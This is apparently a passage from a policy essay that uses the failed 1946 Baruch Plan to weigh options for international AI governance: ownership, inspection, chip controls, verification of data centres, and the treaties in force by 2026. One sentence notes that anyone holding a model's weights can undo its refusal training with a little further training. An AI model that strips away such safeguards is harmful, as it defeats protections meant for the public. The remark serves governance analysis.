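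Even well-informed officials acted without a clear understanding of the situation. Many believed the Soviet Union was too poor to build a bomb soon. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that the Soviet economy in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Stalin could afford a similar project if he was willing to neglect other things. A government that relies on a rival's poverty to keep its lead in AI could make the same mistake.

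They warn that all this comes from a single case, which one large shock might have turned out differently. They therefore put more weight on how people reasoned than on the fact that the plan failed. A simple calculation shows how little one failure proves. Someone who considers every success rate for such schemes equally likely would give the first attempt a one in two chance. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for the next at

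(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After one failure, this is one in three. The estimate should move even less if the next attempt concerns a very different technology.

Some retellings also oversimplify the case, wrongly suggesting that one veto stopped a finished plan. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post that compares the episode to a pause in AI development, says the Soviet Union defeated the proposal in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places the December 1946 vote there too.

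### Ownership, inspection or neither

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She found that most borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and use the boldness of the 1940s to justify discussing bold ideas now, rather than only copying nuclear institutions. The Baruch Plan serves the last two purposes, as a warning and as proof that a government once took such a bold scheme seriously.

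A few writers want to revive international ownership. Hatz, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) return to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They accept that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that no modern body resembles it, but they argue that new technologies may need solutions on that scale. They also describe a milder scheme called "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits with the rest. They acknowledge that this could divide the world into haves and have-nots, which is also a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

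Others propose a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The Authority would also have been a laboratory, but with a monopoly on dangerous work. A joint laboratory without that monopoly would be much easier to set up, but it would leave every national project free to continue.

A study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND treats the plan mainly as a warning about fairness. According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance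 would look like.

This is a sound warning for whoever is ahead, but fairer terms might not have changed Stalin's mind.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay, concludes that a partial agency with specific targets may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency supports this, but that agency has often been unable to make governments act on its findings.

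The campaign group ControlAI, which also wants international agreements, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Its *Cold War to Code War* calls the power that states give up in arms control "largely symbolic" and recommends making it easier for them to do so. That description understates how much control over territory and industry the Authority would have taken.

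People drafting AI treaties have looked to agreements that governments actually signed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a fuller text, meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its commentary cites precedents for each article but notes that a precedent shows only that governments can put a measure in place, not that it will work. The Baruch Plan shows even less, only that one government made an offer.

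A third group considers the nuclear comparison misleading. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), object to the whole non-proliferation model, not just Baruch's version. They argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually. If they are right, an AI authority would struggle to define a violation, because no single step would correspond to building a first bomb.

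Supporters of the draft treaties would reply that superintelligence is such a step, and a more decisive one. The two sides therefore disagree more about where AI is heading than about 1946. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) does not choose one model for all AI. It suggests that a structure like the nuclear one may suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored. How far the most advanced AI meets these conditions depends on some of the features that the 1946 plan relied on.

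### Chips in place of uranium

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants began with uranium because every bomb programme needed it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. Training a leading model, which means adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Most of them come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The chip supply is in some ways easier to control than uranium was. Prospectors found plenty of new ore within a few years, while a country may need decades to build its own advanced chip industry.

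Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024), who make a detailed case for governing AI through its hardware, see two limits to the comparison between chips and nuclear material. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone can copy a trained model's weights. A spy who stole the plans for a bomb still needed plutonium, whereas someone who steals the weights has the finished model and needs far fewer chips to run it than to train it.

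The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given capability also keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. A bomb, by contrast, needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, so inspectors can keep the same threshold. If the computing requirement fell to a third each year, to take an illustrative rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years and 400 in five. An authority would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was inspecting ordinary businesses. Control of chips might therefore delay dangerous AI by some years, but it would not remain effective for as long as control of uranium could have.

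China could see an American proposal for international control of chips much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's proposal. The United States was buying up uranium while it asked other countries to place theirs under the Authority. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though the rules have changed several times.

### Finding a secret project

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them during construction. An AI authority could therefore watch for unexplained demands for power, as the consultants planned to do. But nobody could ban national data centres the way the consultants wanted to ban national mines, because banks, hospitals and shops depend on them. Inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing, which is harder than detecting the data centres and is the kind of question the 1946 plan was designed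 to avoid.

Inspectors would also have less evidence from outside the country being inspected. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days of the first Soviet nuclear test, but training a dangerous AI model produces nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe count being able to check easily without the other side's permission among the advantages of nuclear control. Baker (2023), whom Hatz cites, is more hopeful about AI. He argues that verification could become no harder than it has been for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

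Baker's approach might work for counting chips, but governments would still have to let inspectors in. Unlike a reactor, a data centre may hold commercial secrets, intelligence files and military software on the same kind of machine. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe could therefore be worse for AI, unless engineers can build instruments that measure how much computing a chip has done without revealing what it was for.

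### Safe and dangerous AI

Zaidi and Dafoe write that a technology is easier to control when its dangerous and productive uses can be cleanly separated. They criticise the consultants for gambling on denaturing to separate them. Their point applies strongly to AI. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which is a kind of denaturing. Anyone who has the weights can undo it with a little further training, whereas purifying denatured uranium takes an enrichment plant.

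A limit on the computing used in training is closer to the consultants' other idea, the ban on unlicensed mines and plants. Exceeding the limit would be a violation whatever the developer intended. The rule would be clear but would measure danger poorly, because it could restrict a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one trained on the right biological data. An AI authority might also have to revise the limit every year, which would give whoever set it a great deal of power.

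### Who owns the technology

Governments owned nearly all the atomic plants in the 1940s, so the United States could have transferred Oak Ridge and Hanford by treaty. Private companies now develop most advanced AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing it whatever governments do. A state that wanted to hand this work to an international authority would first have to buy or seize the companies' laboratories. The companies would also want a say in the negotiations. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that organisations like the United Nations are often ill-suited to direct participation by private companies, and often vehemently opposed to it.

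Private ownership of AI is a good argument against copying the Authority, but a weak one against an agency that inspects national projects. Power companies own many of the reactors that international inspectors visit, and their governments require them to cooperate.

AI is also far more useful to the economy than atomic energy was in 1946, when no country yet had a nuclear power station. Governments could then consider giving up national control of an industry that hardly existed, while today they would be giving up control of a technology that millions of businesses already use.

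### The lack of a Hiroshima

People could see what an atomic bomb had done to a city. AI has caused no disaster on that scale, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that its accident risks are subtler, depend more on theory and can sound fantastic. Governments may have to agree on controls before any disaster has led the public to demand them. Bohr and the Franck committee had to argue their case before the bomb was used in August 1945, and neither persuaded the governments they appealed to.

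The response to Hiroshima was less unified than several writers in Hatz's review suggest when they contrast it with today's disagreement about AI. The bombing made international control a serious subject in Washington, but it also led Stalin to begin his crash programme. An AI disaster might likewise frighten some governments into cooperating and convince others that they needed the same capability. Which reaction prevailed would probably depend on the kind of disaster. An accident that nobody could have prevented from spreading across borders would be a better argument for joint control than a successful attack.

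### What governments have agreed

By late 2026 no worldwide body could license an AI project, inspect a data centre without its government's consent or order a company to stop training a model. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, neither of which covers military uses. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. The treaty exempts national defence and relies on governments to enforce it at home. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

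The European Union has gone further within its own market, where its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. These powers do not extend to military systems or to models that developers keep out of Europe.

The General Assembly has given no body a task for AI comparable to the one it gave the UNAEC in 1946.
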